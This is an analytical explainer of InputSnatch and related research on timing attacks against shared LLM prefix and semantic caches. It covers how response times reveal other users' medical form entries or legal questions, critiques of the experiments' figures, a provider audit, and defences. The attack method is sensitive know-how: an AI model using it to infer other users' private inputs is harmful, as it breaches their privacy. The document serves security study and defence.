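# InputSnatch, a timing attack that recovers users' inputs from shared LLM caches

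## How shared caches make response times revealing

InputSnatch is a timing attack on services that run large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Xinyao Zheng and colleagues, most of them at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described it in a paper of the same name in November 2024. Many LLM services store the results of earlier computation in a cache for reuse, and some share a cache between users. A service replies faster when it can reuse a cached result. Zheng and colleagues showed that an ordinary user can exploit this by guessing what someone else has typed, sending the guess, and inferring from the response time whether it was right. They tried the attack on a medical form, where it recovered every field in 12.5% of test cases under realistic limits, and on legal questions, where its success ranged from 43% to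 100% depending on the area of law.

### From prompt to first token

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the reply. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. The time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first output token. Most services stream their replies token by token, so any user can measure TTFT. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured it with a few lines of code that request a single output token and record how long it takes to arrive.

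The model uses a mechanism called attention to relate tokens to one another. In every layer, each token gets a query, a key and a value, which are vectors (lists of numbers). The query represents what the model needs at that position, the key determines which queries the token matches, and the value holds the information that a match passes on. To produce the 500th token, the model needs the keys and values of the previous 499, which no longer change. Serving software therefore stores them in a KV cache in the memory of the GPU, the processor that runs the model, instead of recomputing them at every step.

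A KV cache can also serve later requests because attention in these models only runs backwards, so a token's key and value depend only on that token and those before it. Two prompts that begin with the same 500 tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens. Reuse requires an identical start, because if the first word differs, the later keys and values differ too, even where the text is the same.

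Song and colleagues estimate how much time caching saves for a model with 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Processing one new token takes about two operations per parameter, or 14 billion in total. The GPU performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so this takes about 45 microseconds. For a token already in the cache, the GPU only has to load a stored key vector and value vector for each of the model's 32 layers. Each vector holds 4,096 two-byte numbers, so the total is about half a megabyte. Loading it at 1.5 terabytes a second takes 0.35 microseconds, less than a hundredth of the time needed to process a new token.

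Noise can easily hide a difference of 0.045 milliseconds, but the difference grows with every matching token. In measurements on production hardware, *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) found that the response time for a cached prompt was 37% of the uncached time when the shared beginning was 1,447 tokens long, and 22% when it was 2,119.

### Two kinds of shared cache

A prefix cache is a KV cache that a server reuses across requests that begin with exactly the same tokens. Such requests are common because applications put the same instructions or form template before the user's input.

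Zheng and colleagues attacked vLLM, an open-source serving system that matches prompts in blocks of a fixed number of tokens. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each full block from the block's own tokens and the previous block's hash, so each hash covers all the text up to that point. An example in vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* divides a sentence into "A gentle breeze stirred", "the leaves as children" and "laughed in the distance". A later prompt can reuse the third block only if it begins with the first two. Only full blocks can be reused, so if blocks are four tokens long and a prompt shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one, the server reuses eight of them and recomputes the other two.

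SGLang, another open-source system, keeps its prefixes in a radix tree, a branching index in which a match can end at any token. *Mirage* (2026) points out that in both designs a match lets the server skip work, so the first token arrives sooner. Commercial services tend to match in coarser steps. On Microsoft's Azure, a single differing character in the first 1,024 tokens causes a miss, and beyond that matches grow in steps of 128 tokens. Prompts shorter than 1,024 tokens get no benefit from the cache.

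A semantic cache instead stores past questions with their answers and matches new questions to them by meaning. An embedding model turns each new question into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The cache finds the nearest stored question and scores its similarity to the new one. If the score passes a threshold, the cache returns the stored answer without running the LLM. In GPTCache, the open-source library that both research groups attacked, the operator chooses the threshold. Song and colleagues give the default as 0.8, while one sample configuration in the library's documentation sets it at 0.2. A lower threshold saves more computation but more often returns an answer to the wrong question.

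Suppose that somebody has just asked "Recommend a comedy movie", that each word is one token, and that a block holds four tokens. Two further requests then fare in opposite ways:

| New request | Prefix cache | Semantic cache |
|---|---|---|
| "Give me suggestions for a comedy movie" | Miss: the first word differs | Hit: the meaning is nearly the same |
| "Recommend a comedy movie studio to invest in" | Hit on one block: the first four words match | Miss, if the threshold is strict enough: the question is a different one |

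With a prefix cache, the first token arrives sooner when more of the prompt matches, so one response time can indicate how much of an attacker's guess was right. A semantic cache shows only whether the guess hit or missed, but the difference is much clearer. Song and colleagues found that hits return in milliseconds, while misses can take several seconds. A semantic cache hit reveals the gist of someone's question but not its wording.

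### What the attacker can and cannot do

Zheng and colleagues assume the attacker is an ordinary customer who sends requests through the public interface and times the replies. The attacker has no access to the server and does not know the model's parameters, its training data or the hardware. Encrypting the victim's connection does not prevent the attack, because the attacker never needs to intercept it. The attack works only if the attacker's requests and the victim's reach the same machine and use the same cache, which some commercial providers deliberately prevent.

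The application often supplies the identical start that the attack needs. For example, a medical service might insert each user's age, gender and symptoms into a hidden template. An attacker who fills in the same form gets the same hidden text in front of the guess, without knowing what it is. But if the template began with something unique to each user, such as an account number, no two users' prompts would match beyond that point.

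*Mirage* gives the general form of a probe as P‖c‖R, where P is the start of the victim's prompt that the attacker already knows, c is a guess at what comes next, and R is optional filler that completes the request. If the victim's prompt also continued with c, the server reuses a longer prefix and the reply starts sooner. The attacker then adds c to P and guesses the next piece. OpenAI's current developer guide warns of the same technique, which it calls "cache-hit probing".

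A successful attacker learns that someone sharing the cache entered a certain text, but not who. Zheng and colleagues consider this a major limitation that prevents meaningful use of the stolen data. That seems to understate the risk, since a text can identify the person it concerns. Song and colleagues tested requests that contain a name and a medical condition, and a cache hit on such a request links the name to the condition.

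### Why guessing is hard

Zheng and colleagues name three obstacles, starting with the number of possible inputs. Modern vocabularies can exceed 100,000 tokens, so an input of only ten tokens has about 10^50 possibilities. A cache that matches single tokens makes the search far easier, because the attacker can settle one position before moving to the next. That takes at most 100,000 guesses per position, or a million for all ten. Block matching removes much of this advantage. With blocks of 16 tokens, as in the vLLM set-up that Zheng and colleagues timed, the server saves no further work until the attacker has guessed an entire new block correctly.

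The TTFT is also noisy, because network delays, memory scheduling and other users' requests all shift it. Experiments in *CacheSolidarity* (2026) show that the gap between hits and misses widens as the shared prefix gets longer, and disappears under heavy load, when requests spend most of their time waiting in a queue. On a quieter server, repeating the measurement makes detection much more accurate. Song and colleagues tried to detect whether a single token was in the cache of a 70-billion-parameter model. With one measurement, they caught 88% of the hits and mistook 10% of the misses for hits. When they took ten measurements and required more than five to indicate a hit, the figures were 99% and 0.3%.

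The remaining obstacle is that an attacker can make only a limited number of guesses in practice. Providers restrict how many requests a customer may send per minute. Memory is also finite, and when it fills up, the server discards the entries that have gone unused the longest, which may include the victim's. In Song and colleagues' SGLang set-up, 15 unrelated requests of about 200 tokens each were enough to push out the earlier entries in about five seconds.

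Cached entries also expire, which limits how long an attacker has. Zheng and colleagues assumed that entries expire after 5 to 10 minutes without use, which was typical in 2024, and gave their attack five minutes. Lifetimes have since become longer. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI sets a minimum of 30 minutes by default and 12 hours on request, though it doesn't guarantee that every matching request in that time will be faster. Microsoft offers retention of up to 24 hours. An attacker who shares a cache with the victim can therefore have more time now than Zheng and colleagues allowed.

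A fourth difficulty is that the server caches the attacker's guesses too. If the attacker wrongly guesses "asthma" and sends the same guess again to average out the noise, the second reply comes back fast whatever the victim typed, because the repeated guess matches the attacker's own first attempt. In a semantic cache, even a rewording of an earlier guess can cause such a false hit.

Song and colleagues clear the attacker's own earlier requests from the cache by flooding it with irrelevant ones between measurements. This works well for their main target, the system prompt (the fixed instructions that a developer places before every conversation), because sending the application an ordinary message after the flush loads the prompt again. It works much less well for something that another user typed once, since the flush also removes the entry that the attacker wants to find. In the latest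 version of their paper, Song and colleagues fault InputSnatch for not handling interference from its own requests. This is only partly fair, because Zheng and colleagues recognise the problem. After a miss, their attack moves on to different content, and against a semantic cache it keeps its guesses dissimilar from one another. But this leaves them with one clean measurement per guess, so they cannot remove noise by repeating measurements.

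### What was new in InputSnatch

Zheng and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic investigation of this kind of leak. Song and colleagues had published *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* two months earlier, in September 2024, and had already reported the problem to the developers of SGLang and GPTCache and to several LLM providers. The SGLang team told Song's group that it was one of the first two to report the problem, both within the same week.

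The earlier paper covers both kinds of cache. Song and colleagues attacked the prefix cache by recovering system prompts token by token. They fine-tuned a language model on public system prompts to guess the next token, then used the response time to check each guess. According to the revised version of the paper, this took an average of 5.57 guesses and about 111 requests per recovered token, with a success rate of 89%. Most of the recovered passages were short, however. Among 200 target prompts, the more successful half yielded an average of 11.58 tokens each, and the longest recovered passage was 81 tokens. The model's guesses, rather than the timing, limited how much they could recover. To attack the semantic cache, they looked for requests that linked a particular name with a particular illness, and found 81.4% of them with one probe and 95.4% with five.

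So the claim to be first does not hold for the leak itself or for the idea of exploiting it in both kinds of cache. Zheng and colleagues mainly added a different way of guessing. Their attack on the prefix cache guesses the entire content of one form field, such as the disease history, and moves on only when the response time indicates a match. It also uses what it has already found to guess the rest, since age and gender make some diseases more likely than others and a known disease narrows down the symptoms. InputSnatch's input constructor learns these connections from existing data and proposes the guesses, while its time analyzer infers from the response time how much of a guess was in the cache.

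Guessing whole fields suits a cache that matches in blocks, where one more correct token usually changes nothing. It also makes the attack depend on applications with a fixed template, because a message typed freely into a chat window has no fields to guess one after another. Song and colleagues point out this dependence in their comparison of the two papers.

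## Recovering a patient's form entries from a prefix cache

In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) tested their attack on prefix caches against a simulated medical advice service, modelled on the Chinese platform Zuoshou Doctor. Users fill in a form with six fields: age, gender, disease history, symptoms, duration, and "chief complaint", which here means the kind of advice they want, such as treatment, medication or diet. The service inserts the entries into a hidden prompt template, always in the same order, and sends the result to an LLM.

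Some fields are much easier to guess than others. Age and gender have few possible values, and the chief complaint comes from a menu of ten options. Disease history and symptoms each hold up to five items, which users pick from a menu or type themselves. Duration is free text.

### Confirming one field before guessing the next

Suppose a 33-year-old man with diabetes has just used the service. The attacker opens the same form, enters 33 as the age and fills the other fields at random. The two prompts now match from the start through the template text that follows the age. If the attacker had entered 34, the match would have ended at the age. If neighbouring fields start at least one block apart, the right age always adds at least one complete block to the match.

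The attacker then keeps the age and tries genders, then disease histories, and so on. A hundred ages, two genders and ten chief complaints make 2,000 combinations, but an attacker who can confirm each field separately needs at most 112 guesses. For the full form, Zheng and colleagues put the number of possible inputs at more than 2 × 10^42, so guessing all six fields at once would be infeasible.

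The service also limits disease history and symptoms to 100 characters each and fills unused space with placeholder text, so later fields start at nearly the same place in every prompt. The attacker can therefore tell from the number of cached blocks which field the match has reached. The service lists items in a consistent order, so the attacker doesn't have to try up to 120 arrangements of the same five conditions.

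*Governing the KV Cache* estimates that a 16-token block of unknown text has about 10^83 possible contents, but only 10^8 if the attacker knows everything except an eight-digit account number. The attacker can test a particular number with a single request.

An attacker who changes the guess after every miss can still get false hits, because different guesses can start with the same text. For example, after a failed guess of "hypertension, migraine", a guess of "hypertension, psoriasis" may match a block cached from the first guess.

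### Inferring the match from the response time

Before the attack, the attacker samples the service to learn how the TTFT depends on the amount of cached text. Zheng and colleagues start from the relation

time ∝ (n − k) × n

where n is the number of tokens in the prompt and k is the number already in the cache. The server has to process n − k tokens, and each of them attends to up to n tokens.

An 800-token prompt consists of 50 blocks of 16 tokens. With an empty cache, the relation gives 800 × 800 = 640,000 units of time. With one block cached, it gives 784 × 800 = 627,200, which is 2% less, and every further block saves the same amount. Ordinary fluctuations can hide the saving from a single block. A correct field that adds five blocks is much easier to spot, because it saves 10% of the uncached time.

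Zheng and colleagues found in 30 trials that the response times for neighbouring block counts often overlapped. Their time analyzer therefore keeps several possible counts and weights each by its likelihood.

The relation wrongly implies that the uncached time grows with the square of the prompt length. When *Governing the KV Cache* compared shared beginnings of 1,447 and 2,119 tokens on a 7-billion-parameter model, the uncached time rose from 104.1 to 149.6 milliseconds. The time grew by 44% for 46% more tokens, while the relation predicts 114%. *Mirage* models the uncached time as a fixed overhead plus a constant amount per token, which fits these measurements better. The error matters little for the attack, because under both models the time falls in equal steps at any one prompt length. The fixed overhead just makes each step slightly smaller than 2%.

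To turn response times into block counts, Zheng and colleagues trained three standard machine-learning methods and tested each on 1,000 samples. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, predicted block counts best when trained on 600 timings:

| Prompt length | Exact number of cached blocks | Which fields matched |
|---|---|---|
| 800 tokens | 86.34% | 97.25% |
| 1,600 tokens | 87.13% | 99.70% |

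The other two methods reached 100% accuracy on fields at 1,600 tokens. With 100 timings, gradient boosting's accuracy on blocks fell to 68.43% at 800 tokens and 48.51% at 1,600, but its accuracy on fields stayed above 93%. More timings did not always help. At 800 tokens, accuracy on blocks was 80.13% with 900 timings, six percentage points lower than with 600, so the best figures are probably partly due to chance.

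The field accuracies assume that fields start at least 16 tokens apart. At that minimum distance, a correct entry may add only one block, a difference the analyzer often gets wrong. Zheng and colleagues expect real fields to span several blocks. That seems optimistic for this form unless the template adds much text around each entry, since 100 characters of English are roughly 25 tokens, or one to two blocks.

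A more serious gap is that Zheng and colleagues do not report how often a wrong guess looks like a cache hit. This rate matters because nearly all guesses are wrong. If an attacker makes 1,000 wrong guesses about one victim and 1% of them look like hits, the attacker gets ten false confirmations. After each one, the attacker guesses the next field with a wrong entry already in the prompt, so no guess for that field can match.

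### Four ways to propose guesses

The input constructor needs examples of what patients write. Zheng and colleagues took them from the data that Li, Li and colleagues (2023) published with *ChatDoctor*, a medical chatbot. The data contain about 100,000 patient-doctor conversations from the website HealthCareMagic and 10,000 from iCliniq. Zheng and colleagues selected conversations in which the patient mentioned an age and had GPT-4o sort the contents into the six fields. This produced 16,276 completed forms, and they held back 200 for testing.

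Age and gender have so few possible values that the attack can try them all. For the harder fields, Zheng and colleagues compared four constructors. The baseline picks at random from the field contents in the training data and ignores any connection between fields.

Another constructor uses Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, to rank the candidates by how well they fit the fields already found. For a candidate disease d, the score is

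P(d) × p(age | d) × p(gender | d)

where P(d) is the share of training cases with that disease, and the other two terms measure how typical the victim's age and gender are among those cases. The method is "naive" because it treats age and gender as independent once the disease is known, and "Gaussian" because it models each input with a bell curve. Like the baseline, it can propose only entries that occur in the training data.

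The word-level constructor learns how often individual words occur and which ones go together, then combines them into entries. It can produce combinations that don't appear in the training data, but it has far more candidates to try.

The last constructor uses Llama-3 8B, an open LLM from Meta. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy for each of three fields (disease history, symptoms and duration) to predict that field from the ones already found. For each test case, they ran the model 50 times with high randomness, collected 30 candidates per run, removed duplicates and tried the rest in ranked order.

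### Results with and without practical limits

For the full attack, Zheng and colleagues ran Llama-2 70B on vLLM 0.6.2 with eight Nvidia A40 GPUs, and simulated the victims and the attacker with separate processes. Using a model this large makes the attack easier. *Mirage*'s reimplementation recovered a name and a medical condition in 59.4% of cases on a 14-billion-parameter model, but never on a 1.8-billion-parameter model. *CacheSolidarity* found that the timing gap closes under load, which makes the attack harder when traffic is heavy.

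The victims' inputs were the 200 forms held back from the ChatDoctor data and 200 that GPT-4 wrote. Zheng and colleagues measured success first without limits and then under three limits at once: five minutes per attack, 250,000 tokens of cache memory, and 5,000 requests a minute, which was OpenAI's limit for one class of customer. A field counted as recovered only if the attacker found its exact text.

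| Setting | Constructor | Disease history | Symptoms | Whole form | Mean guesses | Mean tokens | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | Random baseline | 60% | 23.5% | 22% | 6,868 | 283,799 | 1,751 s |
| No limits | Naive Bayes | 59% | 27.5% | 26.5% | 2,904 | 108,650 | 730 s |
| No limits | Word-level | 67.5% | 53.75% | 49% | 502,720 | 11,507,996 | 77,918 s |
| No limits | Fine-tuned Llama-3 8B | 54% | 18% | 10% | 659,920 | 6,599,206 | 101,500 s |
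| All limits | Random baseline | 45.5% | 9% | 8% | 1,350 | 55,926 | 232 s |
| All limits | Naive Bayes | 54% | 13.5% | 12.5% | 1,086 | 40,207 | 276 s |
| All limits | Word-level | 62% | 12.5% | 9.5% | 2,247 | 57,526 | 348 s |
| All limits | Fine-tuned Llama-3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 s |

Zheng and colleagues' headline figures are 62% for diseases, 13.5% for symptoms and 12.5% for complete inputs, but no single constructor achieved all three. The 62% comes from the word-level constructor, which recovered only 9.5% of complete inputs, while the other two figures come from naive Bayes, which recovered 54% of disease histories. *Governing the KV Cache* repeats the 62% and 13.5% together, as if one attack had achieved both.

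The percentages appear to cover all 400 test cases, since 53.75% of 200 is not a whole number. If so, naive Bayes under the limits found the disease history in 216 cases, the symptoms as well in 54 of those, and the whole form in 50. Most attacks that found the disease history therefore failed on the symptoms, while nearly all that found the symptoms also recovered the rest of the form. Naive Bayes found the symptoms in only four more cases than the word-level constructor, which is too few to mean much.

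The random baseline recovered 182 disease histories (45.5%), 36 sets of symptoms and 32 whole forms. Naive Bayes raised the number of whole forms to 50 by using the connections it had learned between fields. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from patients whose entries are common enough to find by drawing at random from a list. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many disease histories were empty or named a single common condition, which would help to explain the baseline's result for that field.

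Without limits, naive Bayes and the baseline found almost the same share of disease histories, as expected if both draw on the same pool of entries. Naive Bayes mostly tries the more likely entries first, which cut the number of guesses by more than half. The order matters much more when time is short, and under the limits naive Bayes found a share 8.5 percentage points higher than the baseline did.

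A real attacker could not achieve the word-level constructor's 49% result. The constructor took almost 22 hours on average and used 46 times as many tokens as the cache could hold, so the server would have discarded the victim's entry long before the constructor finished.

### Why the fine-tuned model failed

Zheng and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned model's collapse to its varied output, which used up too much time and memory. This explanation makes sense because a prefix cache matches only identical text. A language model can express the same condition in many ways, but a guess of "high blood pressure" won't match if the victim wrote "hypertension". Without limits, the constructor needed about 28 hours on average. At that speed, it could make fewer than 2,000 of its 659,920 guesses in five minutes.

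Even so, a success rate of exactly zero is odd. The model found 54% of disease histories without limits, so at least a few common ones should have come up early. The other figures for this constructor look unreliable too. Fifty runs of 30 candidates produce at most 1,500 guesses per field, or 4,500 for the three fields it predicts, far fewer than the reported 659,920. Zheng and colleagues also give the same spread, 6,817,828, for both the number of guesses and the number of tokens, which suggests a copying error. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that language models are bad at this kind of guessing.

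### Did the attack stay within its limits?

The word-level constructor's mean time under the limits was 348 seconds, although the limit was 300. The other times do not fit the limit either. Zheng and colleagues give naive Bayes an average of 276 seconds with a spread of 228, but the standard deviation could be at most about 81 seconds if no attack lasted longer than 300. The baseline's spread of 166 seconds is also too large for its average. Some attacks apparently ran past the limit, in which case the success rates are too high for a strict five-minute cutoff. An extra minute or so would not necessarily have ruined a real attack in 2024, when OpenAI typically kept unused entries for 5 to 10 minutes.

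The limits on guesses and tokens hardly mattered. Naive Bayes made about four guesses a second, while the rate limit allowed 83. Even without limits, it needed only 2,904 guesses and 108,650 tokens on average, both well within the limits for five minutes. Time was therefore the main obstacle. An attacker who sent many guesses at once might get closer to the 26.5% that naive Bayes reached without limits, but simultaneous requests slow one another down, which would make the response times harder to interpret.

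The memory figures may be too low. They come to about 37 tokens per guess for naive Bayes, roughly the length of one or two fields. But when a guess diverges from everything in the cache, the server has to store every complete block from that point on, including the randomly filled later fields and any template text after them. If each guess added 200 tokens, 1,086 guesses would take up about 217,000, close to the limit of 250,000.

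### How realistic were the test inputs?

Half of the test cases came from the same dataset as the constructors' training data. Zheng and colleagues kept these 200 forms out of training, so the constructors had not memorised them. But the forms shared a source and style with the training examples, which makes exact matches more likely than they would be for a new group of patients. The 200 cases from GPT-4 were meant to correct for this. Zheng and colleagues report only pooled results, so readers cannot tell whether the attack did worse on the GPT-4 cases.

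The wording was probably also more uniform than that of real patients. Li and colleagues collected real conversations because patients describe their symptoms in casual language that synthetic data tends to miss, but they then corrected the grammar with software. GPT-4o condensed each conversation into form entries, so the attacker never had to match a patient's own spelling or phrasing. This matters little when users choose from a menu, because the application supplies the exact words. When users type their entries, a single misspelling makes an otherwise correct guess miss.

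## Finding the subject of a legal question from a semantic cache

Zheng and colleagues tested their attack on semantic caches against a simulated legal advice service. They built a database by uploading legal texts to OpenAI's platform, and used GPTCache to reuse answers to similar questions. The service uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) because a model may not know the latest regulations or the relevant case law. It searches the database for passages related to the question and passes them to the model. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which up to 31% of LLM calls were redundant, which explains why developers want a cache that reuses answers.

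### Why hits are easy to spot

After a miss, the service has to search the legal database and then wait for the model to process the question and the retrieved passages, but it skips both steps after a hit.

Zheng and colleagues' time analyzer distinguished cache hits from misses with 100% accuracy. This is much easier than counting cached blocks in the medical attack, because there are only two outcomes and their response times are far apart. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many response times they tested, so rare errors remain possible.

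Some settings would make the attack less reliable. If the application sets the temperature (the randomness of the model's output) above zero, GPTCache skips the cache for a random share of requests, so a correct guess can look like a miss.

### Searching for a matching question

Guessing the question is the hard part because free text has no fields to confirm one by one, and the attacker can't tell from a cache miss how close the guess came. The input constructor therefore uses CrimeKgAssitant, a public collection of about 200,000 legal questions and answers in 13 areas of law, to learn what people tend to ask.

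The constructor groups similar questions into clusters, and similar clusters into larger ones. Questions about divorce, for example, might divide into custody and property. The constructor arranges the clusters in a binary tree, in which every branch splits in two, and weights each branch by the number of questions it contains. The search is depth-first, so it follows one branch down to the smallest clusters before backing up to try another.

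Within a cluster, the constructor tries typical questions near the centre and less typical ones near the edge, adjusting the balance during the search. At each step it proposes several questions and ranks them, partly by how well each represents the rest. It rejects any that are too similar to an earlier guess, to avoid hitting the attacker's own cache entries.

An attacker who keeps guesses apart can still cover every possible question by adding guesses until any new guess would match an earlier one. This could take an enormous number of guesses, and Zheng and colleagues give neither the number of attempts nor a time limit for this attack.

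The size of the cache also limits how many guesses an attacker can make. GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default, and every wrong guess adds one, so roughly 1,000 wrong guesses would push out the victim's question even if nobody else used the service. The attacker may have more time than with a prefix cache. Zheng and colleagues list a default lifetime of seven days for the semantic cache of Portkey, a company that provides access to LLMs.

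### What the 0.9 threshold means

Zheng and colleagues set GPTCache's similarity threshold to 0.9 and describe this as deliberately conservative. The number is less strict than it looks. In the scoring method they used, GPTCache subtracts the distance between two embeddings from 4:

score = 4 − distance

The threshold is a fraction of the maximum score, so a threshold of 0.9 requires a score of at least 3.6, or a distance of at most 0.4.

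The meaning of "distance" depends on the software that stores the embeddings. One option in GPTCache is Faiss, an open-source library for finding similar vectors. According to Faiss' *File MetricType.h*, the measure that GPTCache selects is the squared straight-line distance. GPTCache also scales every embedding to length 1, which gives

distance = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how closely two embeddings agree. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A distance of 0.4 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.8, and GPTCache's default threshold of 0.8 to only 0.6. Zheng and colleagues do not name their storage software, so the conversion is an inference that assumes the software returned the squared distance. If it returned the plain distance, the cut-off would be a cosine similarity of 0.92.

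How closely two questions must match to reach a cosine similarity of 0.8 depends on the embedding model, which Zheng and colleagues do not name either. In the medical questions used in *Mirage*, rewordings of one topic had an average similarity of 0.835, while an attacker's questions about different topics averaged 0.445. A cut-off of 0.8 would accept the average rewording there and reject the average change of topic.

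### Results in 13 areas of law

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 test questions and held back another 30 from the collection. They report one success rate for each area:

| Area of law | Past questions | Success rate | Probable count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 22,646 | 100% | 30 of 30 |
| Property disputes | 12,071 | 100% | 30 of 30 |
| Demolition and resettlement | 7,022 | 100% | 30 of 30 |
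| Contract disputes | 13,765 | 96.67% | 29 of 30 |
| Marriage and family | 39,281 | 93.33% | 28 of 30 |
| Criminal defence | 18,314 | 93.33% | 28 of 30 |
| Administrative litigation | 2,776 | 93.10% | 27 of 29 |
| Labour disputes | 35,011 | 90% | 27 of 30 |
| Debt disputes | 21,925 | 90% | 27 of 30 |
| Medical disputes | 7,285 | 73.33% | 22 of 30 |
| Company law | 10,011 | 70% | 21 of 30 |
| Construction projects | 1,610 | 63.33% | 19 of 30 |
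| Infringement | 10,594 | 43.33% | 13 of 30 |

The counts are inferred from the percentages, which suggest about 30 test questions per area rather than 60. The caption of Zheng and colleagues' table mentions only GPT-4's questions, so the results for the real questions appear to be missing. This matters because GPT-4's questions may be more typical than those of real clients, and typical questions are easier to find.

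The rates are imprecise because there were so few tests. The 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 61% for infringement and about 89% to 100% for an area with 30 successes out of 30. The gap between infringement and the best areas is therefore too large to be chance, but chance could easily explain the gap between 90% and 100%.

Administrative litigation had about a quarter as many past questions as infringement but more than twice the success rate, so the amount of training data does not explain why success rates differ. Infringement may cover a wider range of situations, while people who have had a traffic accident tend to ask similar questions.

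Zheng and colleagues also do not say whether the search started in the right area of law. If it did, the attacker already knew that the victim had asked about a labour dispute, for example, and only had to find the specific problem.

InputSnatch gives a headline figure of 79.5% for this kind of attack without explaining the calculation. The plain average of the 13 rates is about 85%, and weighting each area by its number of past questions gives about 89%. The headline figure might include the missing real questions. If it does, and both sets counted equally, the success rate on real questions would have been about 74%, but this is a guess.

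### What a hit reveals

A hit gives only the gist of a question, so Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the attack with other techniques, such as reconstructing text from embeddings. They appear to count any hit as a success, without separately checking how close the guess was to the victim's question.

Hits on common questions also reveal little. If people ask a legal service every day how to file for divorce, the attacker learns almost nothing from finding that question in the cache. A hit on an unusual question reveals more, but the search is biased towards typical ones.

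Some hits are also false, because two questions can have similar embeddings and still need different answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, give a lower limit for how often this happens:

share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − (share of questions that the stored answer suits ÷ share of questions that hit)

If a stored answer suits 20% of incoming questions but the cache returns it for 25%, at least a fifth of the hits are wrong. A looser threshold raises this minimum share of wrong hits because it produces more hits without making the answer suit more questions.

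A cache hit may reveal more than Zheng and colleagues used. They measured only the time to the first token, but GPTCache also sends the attacker the answer stored for the victim. Legal answers often repeat facts from the question, such as the length of a marriage or the size of a debt. An attacker who reads the answer could learn details that were not in the guess, and could recognise a hit without timing anything. Zhang and colleagues likewise assume that an attacker can detect hits from the consistency of responses as well as their speed.

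The pace of the reply can also be a clue that it came from the cache. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway that passes requests from applications to LLMs, can cache streamed replies. On a hit, it sends the whole stored reply at once instead of at its original pace.

### A test with 40 medical topics

*Mirage* provides a more controlled test of the same weakness. Its attacker has a list of medical topics and tries to find out which one a victim asked about. The test covered three tasks, with 100 trials of each on each of three models:

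| Attacker's task | Chance | No defence | Hits delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether someone asked about a given topic | 50% | 99.2% | 47–54% |
| Pick the right topic out of 10 | 10% | 96–99% | 4–13% |
| Pick the right topic out of 40 | 2.5% | 54–62% | 1–3% |

Without a defence, cache hits were on average 69 to 449 milliseconds faster than misses, with the widest gap on the largest model. Yet the attacker found the right topic among 40 in only 54% to 62% of trials. *Mirage* does not explain why the attacker succeeded less often than in the easier tasks. A longer list gives more chances for a false match and is more likely to include topics closely related to the right one.

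These rates are not directly comparable with the legal results. *Mirage*'s attacker had a complete list that included the right answer, while Zheng and colleagues' attacker had to search an open-ended range of questions. But *Mirage* required the attacker to pick the right topic, which is a stricter test than getting a hit.

The defence in *Mirage* looks for someone trying many different topics in quick succession. It keeps a score that rises by one for each new topic, but not for rewordings of the same topic, and shrinks by 2% every second. When the score passes a threshold of at least 4, the service delays cache hits until they take as long as misses. The defence delayed no ordinary requests in the tests.

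A patient attacker might avoid triggering it. If the attacker tries one new topic every 15 seconds, the score levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.98^15), or about 3.8. At that rate, trying all 40 topics would take ten minutes. *Mirage* reports tests of such slow attacks only for prefix caches, where it argues that the victim's entry would usually disappear during the wait. An entry in a semantic cache may last much longer. Delaying hits also doesn't stop the stored answer from leaking information, and *Mirage* explicitly excludes leaks through the model's output from its scope.

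### Do semantic caches separate users?

GPTCache does not separate users by default. An application can label requests with a session and supply a rule for which stored answers that session may receive. Without a session, GPTCache treats every entry as a candidate.

By default, APISIX separates cache entries by route, the rule that directs a request to a particular service, but not by customer. To separate customers, operators have to identify each one and turn on a setting that adds the customer to the cache key. In Redis' *Use LangCache as the LLM Cache Backend*, restricting a search to one customer's entries is also optional.

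Microsoft also leaves the choice to the operator. Its *llm semantic cache lookup policy* advises adding a user or group identifier to the cache settings to control access between users. The example in *azure openai semantic cache lookup policy* separates entries by subscription instead. If a legal advice service used one subscription for all its clients, the clients would still share a cache.

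## Whether the attack works on real services, and what stops it

Zheng and colleagues did not recover another user's input from a commercial service. They ran their medical and legal attacks on their own test systems. On OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, they measured only that cached prompts produced a first token sooner than uncached ones. This shows that OpenAI caches prompts, but it doesn't show that customers share a cache. Zheng and colleagues also note that OpenAI and DeepSeek isolate their prefix caches, which stops one customer from hitting another's entries.

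### An audit of 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for shared caches in September and October 2024, shortly before InputSnatch appeared. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and the researchers timed the reply. For comparison, they timed random prompts that nobody had sent before.

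They collected 250 timings of each kind. Without caching, both sets should follow the same distribution, so a large difference indicates a cache. To avoid false alarms, they required a difference that chance would produce less than once in 100 million tests. They repeated the test with two users in the same organisation and with two unrelated customers, which showed how widely each provider shared its cache.

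They detected caching at eight providers, and seven of these shared a cache across all customers:

| Provider | Model | Widest sharing detected | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.84 |
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.77 |
| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.90 |
| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1.00 |
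| Microsoft Azure | text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.80 |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.78 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | One organisation | 0.79 |
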